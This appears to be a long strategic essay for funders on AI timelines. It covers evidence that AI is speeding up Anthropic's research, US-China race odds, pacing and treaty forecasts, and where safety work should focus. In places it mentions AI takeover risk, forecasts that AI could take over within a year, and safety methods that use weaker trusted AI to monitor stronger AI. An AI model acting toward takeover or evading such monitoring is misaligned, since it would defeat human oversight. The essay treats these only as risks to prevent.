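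A result this unexpected should cast some doubt on the measurement as well as the model. Suppose a funder had put a 4% probability on a speed-up of at least 1.7, and thought METR was ten times more likely to publish these findings if the speed-up was that large than if it wasn't. The odds would then rise from 4:96 to 40:96, a probability of 29%. To accept the 1.7 outright, the funder would need to trust METR's evidence more than that, or to have already thought the model's forecast of speed-ups was too low.

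The speed-up of individual researchers would have to be much larger than 1.7. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through better software and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three, so it is improving three times as fast as before. If software had contributed two thirds of the original progress, it would now be improving 2.5 times as fast.

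Better software requires experiments, which also need computing power. If researchers' labour and experiments matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling it without more computing power would take nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold speed-up of labour. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about twelvefold in informal polls. Cotra concludes that if each improvement in AI continues to speed up the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

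Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the new evidence into dates for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
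| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the existing model that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives an earlier date partly because it allows AI to keep accelerating its own development. The date moves later if the runs must match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May as well as reach 1.7 by November, because most runs that meet only the November condition are growing faster. All five methods depend heavily on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data, so their rough agreement would mean little if Anthropic's figures were misleading.

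These results support the forecasters' expectation that, barring a deliberate slowdown, a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and so able to automate all white-collar work. They estimate that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, even though most of the quantities they grade have progressed more slowly than in the scenario.

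### Would faster AI research bring superintelligence?

Tadepalli (2026) had largely endorsed METR's findings before changing his mind about their importance. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he objects that they concern only the automation of AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence to arrive late accept that AI may soon do AI research very well. They doubt that it will then quickly master everything else, because that may require data from other fields that nobody can collect quickly. METR's evidence doesn't address this doubt, so it gives them little reason to change their minds.

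The forecasts for the two milestones therefore deserve different amounts of trust. A planner might give a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027, and think that general superiority would then have a one-in-three chance of following before the year ended. That gives the second milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027. If the planner raised the one-in-three chance to 80%, the result would be 48%, which is inside the AI Futures Project's range.

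Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, offers some evidence on whether AI progress would keep accelerating after AI automates its own research. For that to happen, better AI has to supply much more research labour, that labour has to produce much more research despite limited computing power, and the research has to produce still better AI. Davidson now thinks that AI supplies extra labour much more readily than he had believed. If extra labour has already doubled the rate of progress, computing power can't be as severe a constraint as some economists have argued, though it could become a severe constraint later. He now considers early automation of AI research much more likely than he did before, and an intelligence explosion moderately more likely but far from inevitable.

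### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Tadepalli also questions METR's 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power to test their ideas. In a model by Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

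labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If a company has twice as much experimental compute as the trend would predict, its software progress is 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37 times as fast. Its overall progress, which also depends on training compute, is 1.24 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, the extra compute would account for about 31% of a doubling in the pace of overall progress, leaving at most 69% for AI. A later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 28 November 2026), puts AI's share below 50%. It is hard to tell from outside Anthropic which estimate is right, because METR did not verify how the company allocates its compute.

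Even if Tadepalli is right, Anthropic may still be progressing twice as fast as before, and extending its current pace gives an early date. His argument matters more for whether the pace will keep rising. If AI is causing most of the acceleration, it can cause more as it improves, whereas any extra computing power has to be obtained.

He also finds the staff's reports of a twelvefold speed-up implausible, and tests a lower figure of seven. In Greenblatt's model, researchers who work seven times as fast make 7^0.55 ≈ 2.9 times as much software progress. Taking away 91% of their experimental compute would cancel that gain, because 0.09^0.45 is about 1/2.9. So if the figure of seven were true, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of that compute to losing its best AI models, but Tadepalli suspects that its researchers would disagree.

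OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. In the same model, this implies a speed-up of about 1.3. The survey is probably a better guide than the polls at Anthropic, in which staff replied with emoji, because respondents had to consider what they would give up. But it covers a different company, and it compares the best current AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

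Another reason for doubt is that Google DeepMind has recently caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI on public benchmarks. Many people, including Tadepalli, had assumed that those companies' stronger internal models would keep them ahead. If AI assistance were already decisive, catching up should have been harder. However, DeepMind's unreleased models may still be weaker than theirs, which public benchmarks wouldn't show.

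*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how companies use AI for real research. Estimates based on METR's tests put the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at 33 times what OpenAI observes internally and 41 times what Google does. For the AI 2027 scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and the gap between the forecasts and the company data has been growing.

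A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the length of real tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would take about 20 months to reach the benchmark estimates, and longer if growth were slower. Someone who thinks automating AI research requires long, messy tasks could therefore accept METR's measurements and still push the forecast date back by two years or more. This is a serious problem for forecasts based on task length, but less so for those based on Anthropic's overall rate of progress.

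### The range of current forecasts

Informed people still disagree widely, partly because they are forecasting different events. In his review of the reactions, Mowshowitz says he would be surprised but not shocked if, without any slowdown, there were nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

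Ord's distribution for transformative AI, published in March 2026, is much broader. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from about 2029 to 2126. In the Forethought essay, he gives two reasons for such a wide range. The first is that well-informed people from different fields disagree, so anyone with a narrow distribution has to assume that many of them are seriously mistaken. The second is that many of those people have wide distributions themselves. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had very different medians for AI that could replace 99% of remote jobs, but their distributions overlapped a lot. By the time of the essay, Kokotajlo's distribution had moved later and Erdil's earlier.

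Ord wrote before METR's assessment, so his figures don't take it into account. His argument from disagreement still applies, but the forecasters he would be averaging have since changed their estimates. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to two forecasters, one who puts the chance of transformative AI before 2028 at 50% and one who puts it at 5%. The average is 27.5%. If the second forecaster moves to 15% after reading METR's report, the average rises to 32.5%. The funder should take this change into account even though neither forecaster has persuaded the other.

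### Can a funder correct for past errors?

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI's abilities, but it is hard to choose a single factor for moving every date earlier. In August 2025, Todd expected it to take more than four years for AI to score nearly 100% on FrontierMath, and it took about one. Applying the same factor of four to Ord's median, which was 12 years away, would move it to 2029. But progress has been slower than AI 2027 predicted, at 75% of the scenario's pace, and dividing Ord's 12 years by 75% would move the median to 2042.

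Test scores have risen faster than forecasters expected, while the economy has behaved much as they expected. This supports earlier dates for a superhuman AI researcher, whose work is largely programming and experiments, more than for effects that depend on how quickly companies and governments adopt AI. Forecasters who have already corrected their mistakes, as Todd did in 2025, may need no further correction, because adjusting their new forecasts would count the same evidence twice.

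No forecast of when transformative AI will arrive has been scored yet, and the first substantial test of the November forecasts will come only at the end of 2027. Suppose one forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving by then, another gives it 45% and a third 5%. If it arrives, the outcome will favour the first forecaster over the third by 12 to one, but over the second by only four to three. If it doesn't, the outcome will favour the third over the first by about 2.4 to one. So its failure to arrive by then would be much weaker evidence against people who expect AI soon than its arrival would be against those who think it almost impossible.

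## How likely is each outcome of the AI race and of attempts to coordinate?

The funder's scenarios differ in when advanced AI arrives, who leads in AI, and whether companies or governments agree to slow it down. Forecasters have studied the arrival date much more than the other two variables, and the few estimates of those are rough. Who leads and whether there is an agreement also depend on each other and on the arrival date, so the funder can't estimate each one separately.

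### Who would lead at each date?

The Forethought note gives the most explicit estimates. In it, MacAskill puts the chance that the US beats China at 95% if advanced AI arrives in 2027, falling to 50% if it arrives in 2045. He and Taylor also estimate the chance that a country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else could stop it from getting its way.

| Arrival | US wins the race (MacAskill) | Any country gains a decisive advantage (MacAskill) | US gains one (Taylor) | China gains one (Taylor) |
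|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 95% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| 2035 | 80% | 75% | 55% | 30% |
| 2045 | 50% | 60% | 35% | 50% |

A country could win the race without dominating the world. MacAskill gives a 60% chance that any country gains a decisive advantage by 2045. If the two countries are equally likely to gain it, the US has a 30% chance of dominance. Taylor is more pessimistic about the American position. On her figures for 2035, if either country gains a decisive advantage, there is about a 65% chance that it is the US.

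Both expect China's chances to improve with time. The US now controls the supply of advanced chips, but China may learn to make its own. A later intelligence explosion is also more likely to depend on producing huge numbers of chips than on better software, and China may be able to expand its industry faster. These are reasonable arguments that China's chances will rise, but they don't show by how much. Someone with no information about a race between two countries would also give even odds for 2045.

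The evidence on the current gap is better. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He was arguing that a six-week delay is a real sacrifice for Anthropic, so he had some reason to stress how close the race is. Still, if AI research is automated in 2027, China has about a year to close the gap, which fits MacAskill's high odds for that date. A lead of a few months in 2026 is very weak evidence about the gap in 2045.

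Part of China's progress also comes from copying. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies can distil American models, by training their own models on the outputs of better ones, and steal American algorithms. A company that relies on copying may stay a few months behind for years without being able to take the lead. But theft could also leave the US with little advantage from winning the race. In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues say that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

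There is even less evidence about individual companies. The Forethought researchers think one of today's leaders would very likely be first in 2027, but that another company or a government project might have overtaken today's leaders by 2035. They give no numerical probabilities. The market prices on who will have the best model cover only the next few months.

### Why the variables have to be weighted together

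Suppose the funder gives arrival in 2027 a 50% chance, 2035 a 30% chance and 2045 a 20% chance. With MacAskill's odds, the overall chance of a US win is

0.50 × 95% + 0.30 × 80% + 0.20 × 50% = 81.5%

This happens to be close to the figure for 2035, but it is more than 13 points too low for 2027 and more than 30 points too high for 2045. If the funder wrote down "82% US, 18% China" and multiplied it by the probability of each date, the scenarios would get the wrong weights:

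| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US leads | 47.5% | 24.0% | 10.0% | 81.5% |
| China leads | 2.5% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 18.5% |
| China leads, if the funder multiplies the totals | 9.3% | 5.6% | 3.7% | 18.5% |

The mistake matters for a project such as building a community of AI safety researchers in China. Suppose the project would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point if China leads in 2045, by 0.3 points if China leads in 2035, and by nothing otherwise. Its value is 0.10 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.118 points. With the figures in the bottom row, its value would appear to be only 0.054 points, less than half as much. This is because most of the funder's 18% would fall in years when the community does not yet exist or is too small to help.

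Which country leads also affects which dangers deserve attention. Taylor thinks that if China gained a decisive advantage, there would be about a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power. If the US gained it, she puts the chance of a coup at 22% for AI arriving in 2027, 10% for 2035 and 7% for 2045, because she expects AI to improve more slowly at later dates and the world to be better prepared. Multiplying these figures by each country's chance of gaining the advantage gives, for 2027, about 19 percentage points of risk from the US (0.85 × 22%) and 5 from China (0.10 × 50%). For 2045, it gives about 2 from the US and 25 from China. If the work is equally hard in both countries, someone who wants to prevent a seizure of power should focus on American companies and officials if AI comes early, and on China if it comes late.

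### What counts as coordination?

People use the word "coordination" for anything from a regular meeting to a treaty that halts AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose one of the strictest versions. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's safe AI. Because the two sides don't trust each other, the proposal relies heavily on ways for each to verify that the other is complying. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests a pact built around shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

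Other proposals need only one country to act. In their August article, Lifland and colleagues define "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed within a given jurisdiction, which could be the US alone. The week before, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to make pacing possible.

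Governments have so far agreed to something much weaker. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and set up a channel for talks on the risks and benefits of AI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). If someone had asked forecasters in August whether the two countries would cooperate on AI risk by the end of the year, the right answer would now depend on whether setting up talks counts as cooperation.

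Before the summit, commentators mostly described the odds in words instead of numbers. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst dangers. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also doubted that the two leaders would slow AI but didn't rule it out. These judgments are sensible, but "unlikely" could mean 2% or 30%, and a funder deciding whether to pay for work on verification needs to know which.

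### Forecasts of a slowdown

In 2023, Metaculus made an early attempt to produce numerical estimates at a two-day workshop it ran with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of AI. The organisers described four possible worlds in 2030 that differed in the speed of takeoff and how much companies and countries cooperated. Experts listed developments that could lead to each world and ranked them. The organisers and experts then identified policies that might affect the top twenty or so, and teams of experts and professional forecasters estimated probabilities.

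Participants put the chance of more than ten companies or other actors being at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51% or 68%, depending on hardware policy. However, only about 20 people took part, and five or six answered each question on average, so one person changing their mind could have moved a median by several points.

The participants also wrote a story about how a lasting pause might happen. Terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal builds support for a treaty that bans the largest training runs. China resists at first, then joins in return for access to AI hardware. In the story, China is at least five years behind, so it gives up little by stopping. If the real gap is six to twelve months, as Amodei believes, China would be giving up a realistic chance of catching up and would presumably demand much more.

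The best recent numbers come from a panel at the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. The panel gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of any kind, including voluntary action by companies, will delay TED-AI by a year or more (Oscar's December 2026 post, *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*). TED-AI is the AI Futures Project's name for AI that equals or surpasses the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work.

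The eight forecasters disagreed widely. Four gave a 25–30% chance that rules imposed by the US government would cause a delay of at least one month, and the other four gave 55–70%. The lower group tended to expect AI sooner, which would leave governments less time to act. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two years ranged from 17% to 80%. Combined with the panel's 19% chance of a one-year delay, these estimates give a 3–15% chance of a two-year delay.

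Much of the second disagreement concerned China. Forecasters differed on how fast it would catch up and whether it would agree to slow down along with the US. If the US slows down alone, it can wait only until China catches up. A nine-month lead would last nine months if China kept its usual pace, or 18 months if China slowed to half that pace because it had fewer American advances to copy.

The published estimates describe quite different events:

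| Event | Probability | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pauses AI training by the end of October 2026 | 40% | Polymarket traders, 10 October |
| US government rules delay TED-AI by at least a month | 25–30% or 55–70% | Two halves of the Swift Centre panel |
| Deliberate pacing of any kind delays TED-AI by at least a year | 19% | Swift Centre panel |
| Enough political will for Greenblatt's Plan A or Plan B | 15% | Charbel Raphael's table |

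None of these figures is the probability of a US-China treaty. The last two look similar but measure different things. A government could have the will for Plan B and still fail to delay AI by a year, and a few companies could cause a delay without any government plan. The Polymarket contract that 24/7 Wall St. reported covered only October, so it did not count Anthropic's later decision to postpone a training run from November to January.

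The Swift panel is probably the best starting point because its question has a clear threshold and concerns politics, where generalist forecasters have their strongest record. But the panel has only eight people, and nobody will be able to observe directly when TED-AI would have arrived without the pacing.

Oscar points out that a slowdown is also more likely if AI is very dangerous, because an alarming accident that prompts one is more likely. In an invented example, AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, the risk of catastrophe is 60% without a slowdown and 30% with one. If it is easy, the figures are 10% and 5%. The chance of a slowdown is 30% in the hard case and 8% in the easy one, an average of 19%. The total risk is then 30.3%. Someone who assumed a 19% chance of a slowdown in both cases would get 31.7%, which is slightly too high because slowdowns tend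 to happen where they reduce the risk most.

### When the odds depend on what people do

A low probability of coordination doesn't make it a bad cause. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a treaty, and a campaign would raise it to 8%. If the risk of AI takeover is 40% without a treaty and 10% with one, the campaign lowers the total risk by

(8% − 5%) × (40 − 10) = 0.9 percentage points

The campaign deserves credit for the three points it adds, not for the full 8%, which would make it look worth 2.4 points.

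It is very hard to estimate how much a campaign would change the odds of a treaty, but a funder can calculate how much it would have to change them to match the next best grant. If that grant would lower the risk by 0.5 points, the campaign has to raise the chance of a treaty by at least 0.5/30, or about 1.7 points. People who know the politics may be able to say whether that is plausible, even if they can't distinguish a 2.5-point increase from a 3.5-point one.

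Projects can also make each other more valuable. Suppose a second grant would improve verification, which cuts the risk under a treaty from 10% to 6%. The grant is worth 5% × 4 = 0.2 points on its own, and 8% × 4 = 0.32 points if the campaign also goes ahead. It would be worth even more if it made governments more willing to sign. According to Wagman, restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, so better verification could easily do more good by making a treaty possible than by making it stricter.

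The probabilities also depend on who is deciding. The funder had to forecast whether Anthropic would pause, but for Amodei this was largely a choice. A president has more power than either of them over the odds of a treaty. The Swift forecasters thought that individual American states were more likely than the federal government to try pacing but less able to cause long delays. Federal action would be more effective, but would need the support of the president or of two thirds of both houses of Congress. Campaigns for state and federal action therefore need separate estimates.

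### Arrival dates that assume no slowdown

The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, like many published forecasts, assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Readers who overlook this assumption will expect such AI sooner than the forecast implies.

Oscar combined the Swift panel's estimates with the AI Futures Project's forecasts. For each forecaster, he took a distribution of TED-AI arrival dates that assumed no extra pacing and added delays drawn at random from the panel's combined estimate. The median delay was about four months, but a few very long delays raised the mean to about eight. With the delays added, the forecasters' median dates for TED-AI were seven to nine months later.

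Such a change affects some projects much more than others. In Oscar's example, someone raises their probability that TED-AI will not arrive by the end of 2028 from 20% to 40%. A project that yields benefits only after 2028 would double in value. A project that helps only if TED-AI arrives by then would lose a quarter of its value, because the probability of that falls from 80% to 60%. The value of the student training would less than double, because the training needs most of a decade and an extra eight months hardly helps.

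His calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely on every timeline, which he doubts. People may be more frightened on short timelines, but on long ones governments have time to understand the problem and pass laws, and he expects the second effect to be larger. Suppose the chance of arrival in 2027 is 50% without a slowdown. If a delay of a year or more has a 19% chance whatever the date, the chance of arrival in 2027 drops to 0.81 × 50% = 40.5%, ignoring shorter delays. If a delay that long instead has a 10% chance when AI is on course for 2027 and a 28% chance when it is on course for later, the average is still 19%, but the chance of arrival in 2027 drops only to 45%. The early scenarios would then lose little probability, and the late ones would move even later.

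### How much delay does one decision buy?

Anthropic's slowdown is a useful test of how much a company can change the date. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a sequel to Amodei's September essay calling for slower AI development. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He also said that no incident had prompted the delay.

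The AI Futures Project's model suggests that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. Six weeks of waiting produces so little delay because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Other measures would do more:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
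|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones pretraining by six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for TED-AI, 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months for a superhuman AI researcher, 3.5–5 months for TED-AI |
| 15% cap on computing power for research into new capabilities, from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

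The figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same model. The total delay can exceed 60 days because the waiting period applies to every new AI model. But researchers can keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay. The estimated 126 days is about a third of a year, while Amodei hopes that pacing could add a year or two.

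The rough estimate for the cap comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They propose that companies move computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and to safety research, with independent auditors checking the figures. They think the year gained would most likely still be too short to prevent AI takeover, and that governments should use it to negotiate something more durable.

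Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. If it kept the wait throughout takeoff, the wait and the postponed training run would together delay TED-AI by about a month. This is consistent with the view of some Swift forecasters that a month's delay may already be certain. The match between these estimates is only mildly reassuring, because they mostly rest on one group's model, which had badly underestimated the recent acceleration.

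The estimate of two or three days also leaves out any influence on other people. In September, the same month that Amodei called for a slowdown, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company was easing off too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also notes that OpenAI wants to pace development. It is hard to tell whether one company's restraint caused the other's. But if Anthropic's postponement raised the chance of a one-year slowdown across the industry by one percentage point, that would add 0.01 × 365, or about 3.7 days, to the expected delay. This is more than the direct effect, so an estimate of how much a voluntary pause achieves depends mainly on how it affects everyone else's decisions.

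### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts about AI can change the outcomes they predict, because governments and companies act on them. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the forecast AI 2027. Sarma and colleagues describe how such influence can work in either direction. Forecasts of fast progress attract money and talent, which can speed AI up, but they also signal urgency to regulators. Forecasts of slow progress can discourage investment or make people complacent.

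Predicting a race can cause one. Suppose racing is worth 4 units to each of two countries whatever the other does, while restraint is worth 10 if the other also holds back and 0 if it doesn't. A government that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q expects 10q from restraint, so it should hold back only if q is above 40%. Both governments will race if they believe a forecast that puts q at 30%, and both will hold back if they believe one that puts it at 60%, so either forecast will seem accurate afterwards.

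Verification makes coordination less fragile. If a country can catch a cheating rival early and resume its own work, it might end up with 3 units instead of nothing when its trust is misplaced. Restraint is then worth 10q + 3(1 − q), which is more than 4 whenever q is above one in seven, so a forecast of 30% would no longer lead the country to race.

The example assumes that both governments would rather have everyone hold back than win the race, which may be false. Trump told reporters shortly before the summit, "Whoever wins with AI wins." If winning against a rival that holds back were worth 12 units, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, so no forecast of the rival's behavior would give a government reason to hold back. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have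 also declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. In the CBS News article *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts warned that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff".

Pessimism about treaties can be self-fulfilling in a similar way. Imagine ten funders who could each raise the chance of a treaty by one point. If they all see a forecast of 5% and spend their money elsewhere, the chance stays at 5%, when together they could have raised it to 15%. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland replies that the US should pause soon to show China that it is serious, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if China seems determined to race regardless. If American leaders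 assume a pause is infeasible, they will never make the attempt that could show whether it is. But if they follow Lifland's plan and he is wrong about China, the US will have used up part of its lead.

A forecast can also help people cooperate. Sarma and colleagues compare AI timelines with Moore's Law. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. The semiconductor industry later built its technology roadmaps around this trend, so that chipmakers, investors and governments could plan for the same dates. Every company knew it would fall behind if it missed those dates, and Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

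Shared AI timelines could similarly give safety researchers, infrastructure planners and regulators a common date to prepare for. However, chipmakers were all trying to reach their target, while many people who forecast superintelligence in 2027 hope to prevent it. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and people at AI companies belong to the same social circles, so they may agree on a date because they made the same mistake.

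If governments slow AI down because they believe forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, none will arrive that year and the forecasters may look foolish. But their forecasts assumed no substantial slowdown, so the outcome wouldn't test them. This would be clear after a treaty, but much less clear after a string of postponed training runs and waiting periods, because people could argue for years about whether the slowdown was substantial.

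## Should safety work concentrate on scenarios where advanced AI comes early?

Many people in AI safety focus on scenarios where advanced AI arrives within a few years, and some would do so even if they thought later arrival was more likely. They believe they have more leverage in early scenarios, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, today's companies and techniques will still matter, and the risk is probably higher. They also think work on later scenarios can wait. Others think the field neglects some of the best opportunities, which take five or ten years to produce results.

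### The case for early scenarios

If advanced AI arrives early, the people already working on safety will have done a large share of all the safety work completed before it arrives. In the Forethought note on short timelines, MacAskill and Taylor report that the effective altruism movement, which has close ties to AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, a field would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. If the value of an additional person is inversely proportional to the size of the field, an additional person in 2035 would contribute between a sixth and a half as much as one in 2027.

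However, anyone who prepares for a later date can benefit from the same growth. At 25% a year, someone who spends 2027 recruiting instead of doing research might have six people in place by 2035. If each adds a sixth as much as a researcher in 2027, together they match that researcher. So neglect is a reason to prioritise early scenarios only if the total effort grows faster than one's own investments. MacAskill and Taylor give a good reason to expect this. With more time, governments and other large institutions will probably notice the danger and spend heavily on it.

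Early scenarios are also easier to plan for. If AI research is automated by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely have done it, and many safety researchers work at those companies or know people who do. They would have much less access to a government project or a Chinese company. Ord points out in his Forethought essay that nine years before he wrote it, there were no large language models. Anyone who wrote detailed safety plans then for the AI of 2026 would probably have planned for the wrong kind of machine. This is a strong objection to detailed technical work for distant dates, but a weaker objection to training people, who can learn about whatever machines arrive.

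Multiplier similarly distinguishes a master's degree taken now, which loses value if the field becomes crowded, from research aimed at a distant date, which may also address the wrong problem.

The risk is probably higher if AI comes early. MacAskill and Taylor expect early arrival to go with a fast takeoff, which leaves people less time to react. Many safety methods also use weaker, trusted AI systems to train and monitor stronger ones, and this works less well when abilities jump. But today's systems gain a detailed understanding of human values from human writing, while a later kind of AI might learn only by winning games or completing tasks, which could make it harder to align. MacAskill and Taylor still think early arrival is riskier overall, but higher risk doesn't necessarily mean that safety work focused on early scenarios achieves more.

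The claim that work on late scenarios can wait rests partly on how much time each scenario allows. Suppose a planner with 500 staff thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in two years or in ten. If all 500 work on the early scenario for two years and AI doesn't arrive, they can spend the next eight years on the late one. The late scenario then gets 4,000 staff-years of work and the early one 1,000, even though the planner ignored the late one at first. Delaney adds that switching from early to late scenarios is easier than the reverse, because late arrival leaves time to make a new plan.

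But extra staff can't always make up for a late start, so some work has to begin before anyone knows whether there will be time to finish it. If a treaty needs eight years of negotiation and testing, starting in 2029 instead of 2027 means it won't be ready for AI that arrives in 2035 or 2036. If a movement grows by 25% a year, starting two years late makes it 36% smaller whenever AI arrives.

### The case for later scenarios

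Ord's best examples of slow work are two projects that grew but would not have looked impressive after two years. He and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their help.

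These examples are successes, though, and a fair estimate must also include the organisations that closed and the fields that never attracted anyone. A project with a one-in-ten chance of doing a hundred times as much good as the alternative, and otherwise none, has ten times the expected value. That is still excellent, but much less than the successes suggest. Investing in careers is less risky. Delaney notes that many people in AI safety are still junior, so they will probably have more influence if AI comes later.

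Money is also easier to use well over a longer period. MacAskill and Taylor think a shortage of skilled people would limit safety work on short timelines, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before new organisations can grow and train staff. With a slower takeoff, which they expect if AI comes late, funders might be able to pay for large numbers of human-level AI workers to do safety research. This would require a period when AI systems can do the research and people can still control them. Governments and companies could also pay for these AI workers, so a private funder's money might make less difference by then.

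Some projects make sense only if there is time to finish them. Ord gives the example of a European or international alternative to American AI in Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July 2026. He argues that there is no point in starting one if transformative AI is two years away, but that it could be the most important project of all if transformative AI is ten years away.

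Political change is also likely to create different opportunities later, though not necessarily better ones. Delaney suggested in spring 2026 that safety advocates might achieve more under a later administration if Trump's is unusually unlikely to listen to them. That argument is weaker now that Trump has agreed to talks with China about AI risks. Ord thinks mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters, and that governments may take over frontier AI development from companies. But he warns that by 2035, people who predicted dramatic change may have lost their credibility, and China may have invaded Taiwan, which makes most of the West's advanced chips.

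The remaining argument concerns the quality of the future if humanity survives. If the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is 60% when AI comes early and 85% when it comes late, an improvement to the future that follows is worth about 40% more in the late scenario, because that future is more likely to happen. MacAskill and Taylor can't tell whether such improvements will be easier to achieve later. People will understand the problems better, but the safety community will probably have less influence over whoever builds the AI. Each year before superintelligence also brings some risk of an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers. MacAskill and Taylor's rough estimates of the future's value were highest for superintelligence arriving in 2035.

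### Hedging or betting?

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, which means giving that scenario somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He contrasts this with betting on early arrival, which means acting as if it were going to happen. In the interview, he compares the problem to a volcano that might erupt within a year or might not erupt for ten. The town below needs an evacuation plan immediately, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava. If the mayor orders only the evacuation plan and the eruption comes late, the town will have wasted years it could have spent on the earthworks.

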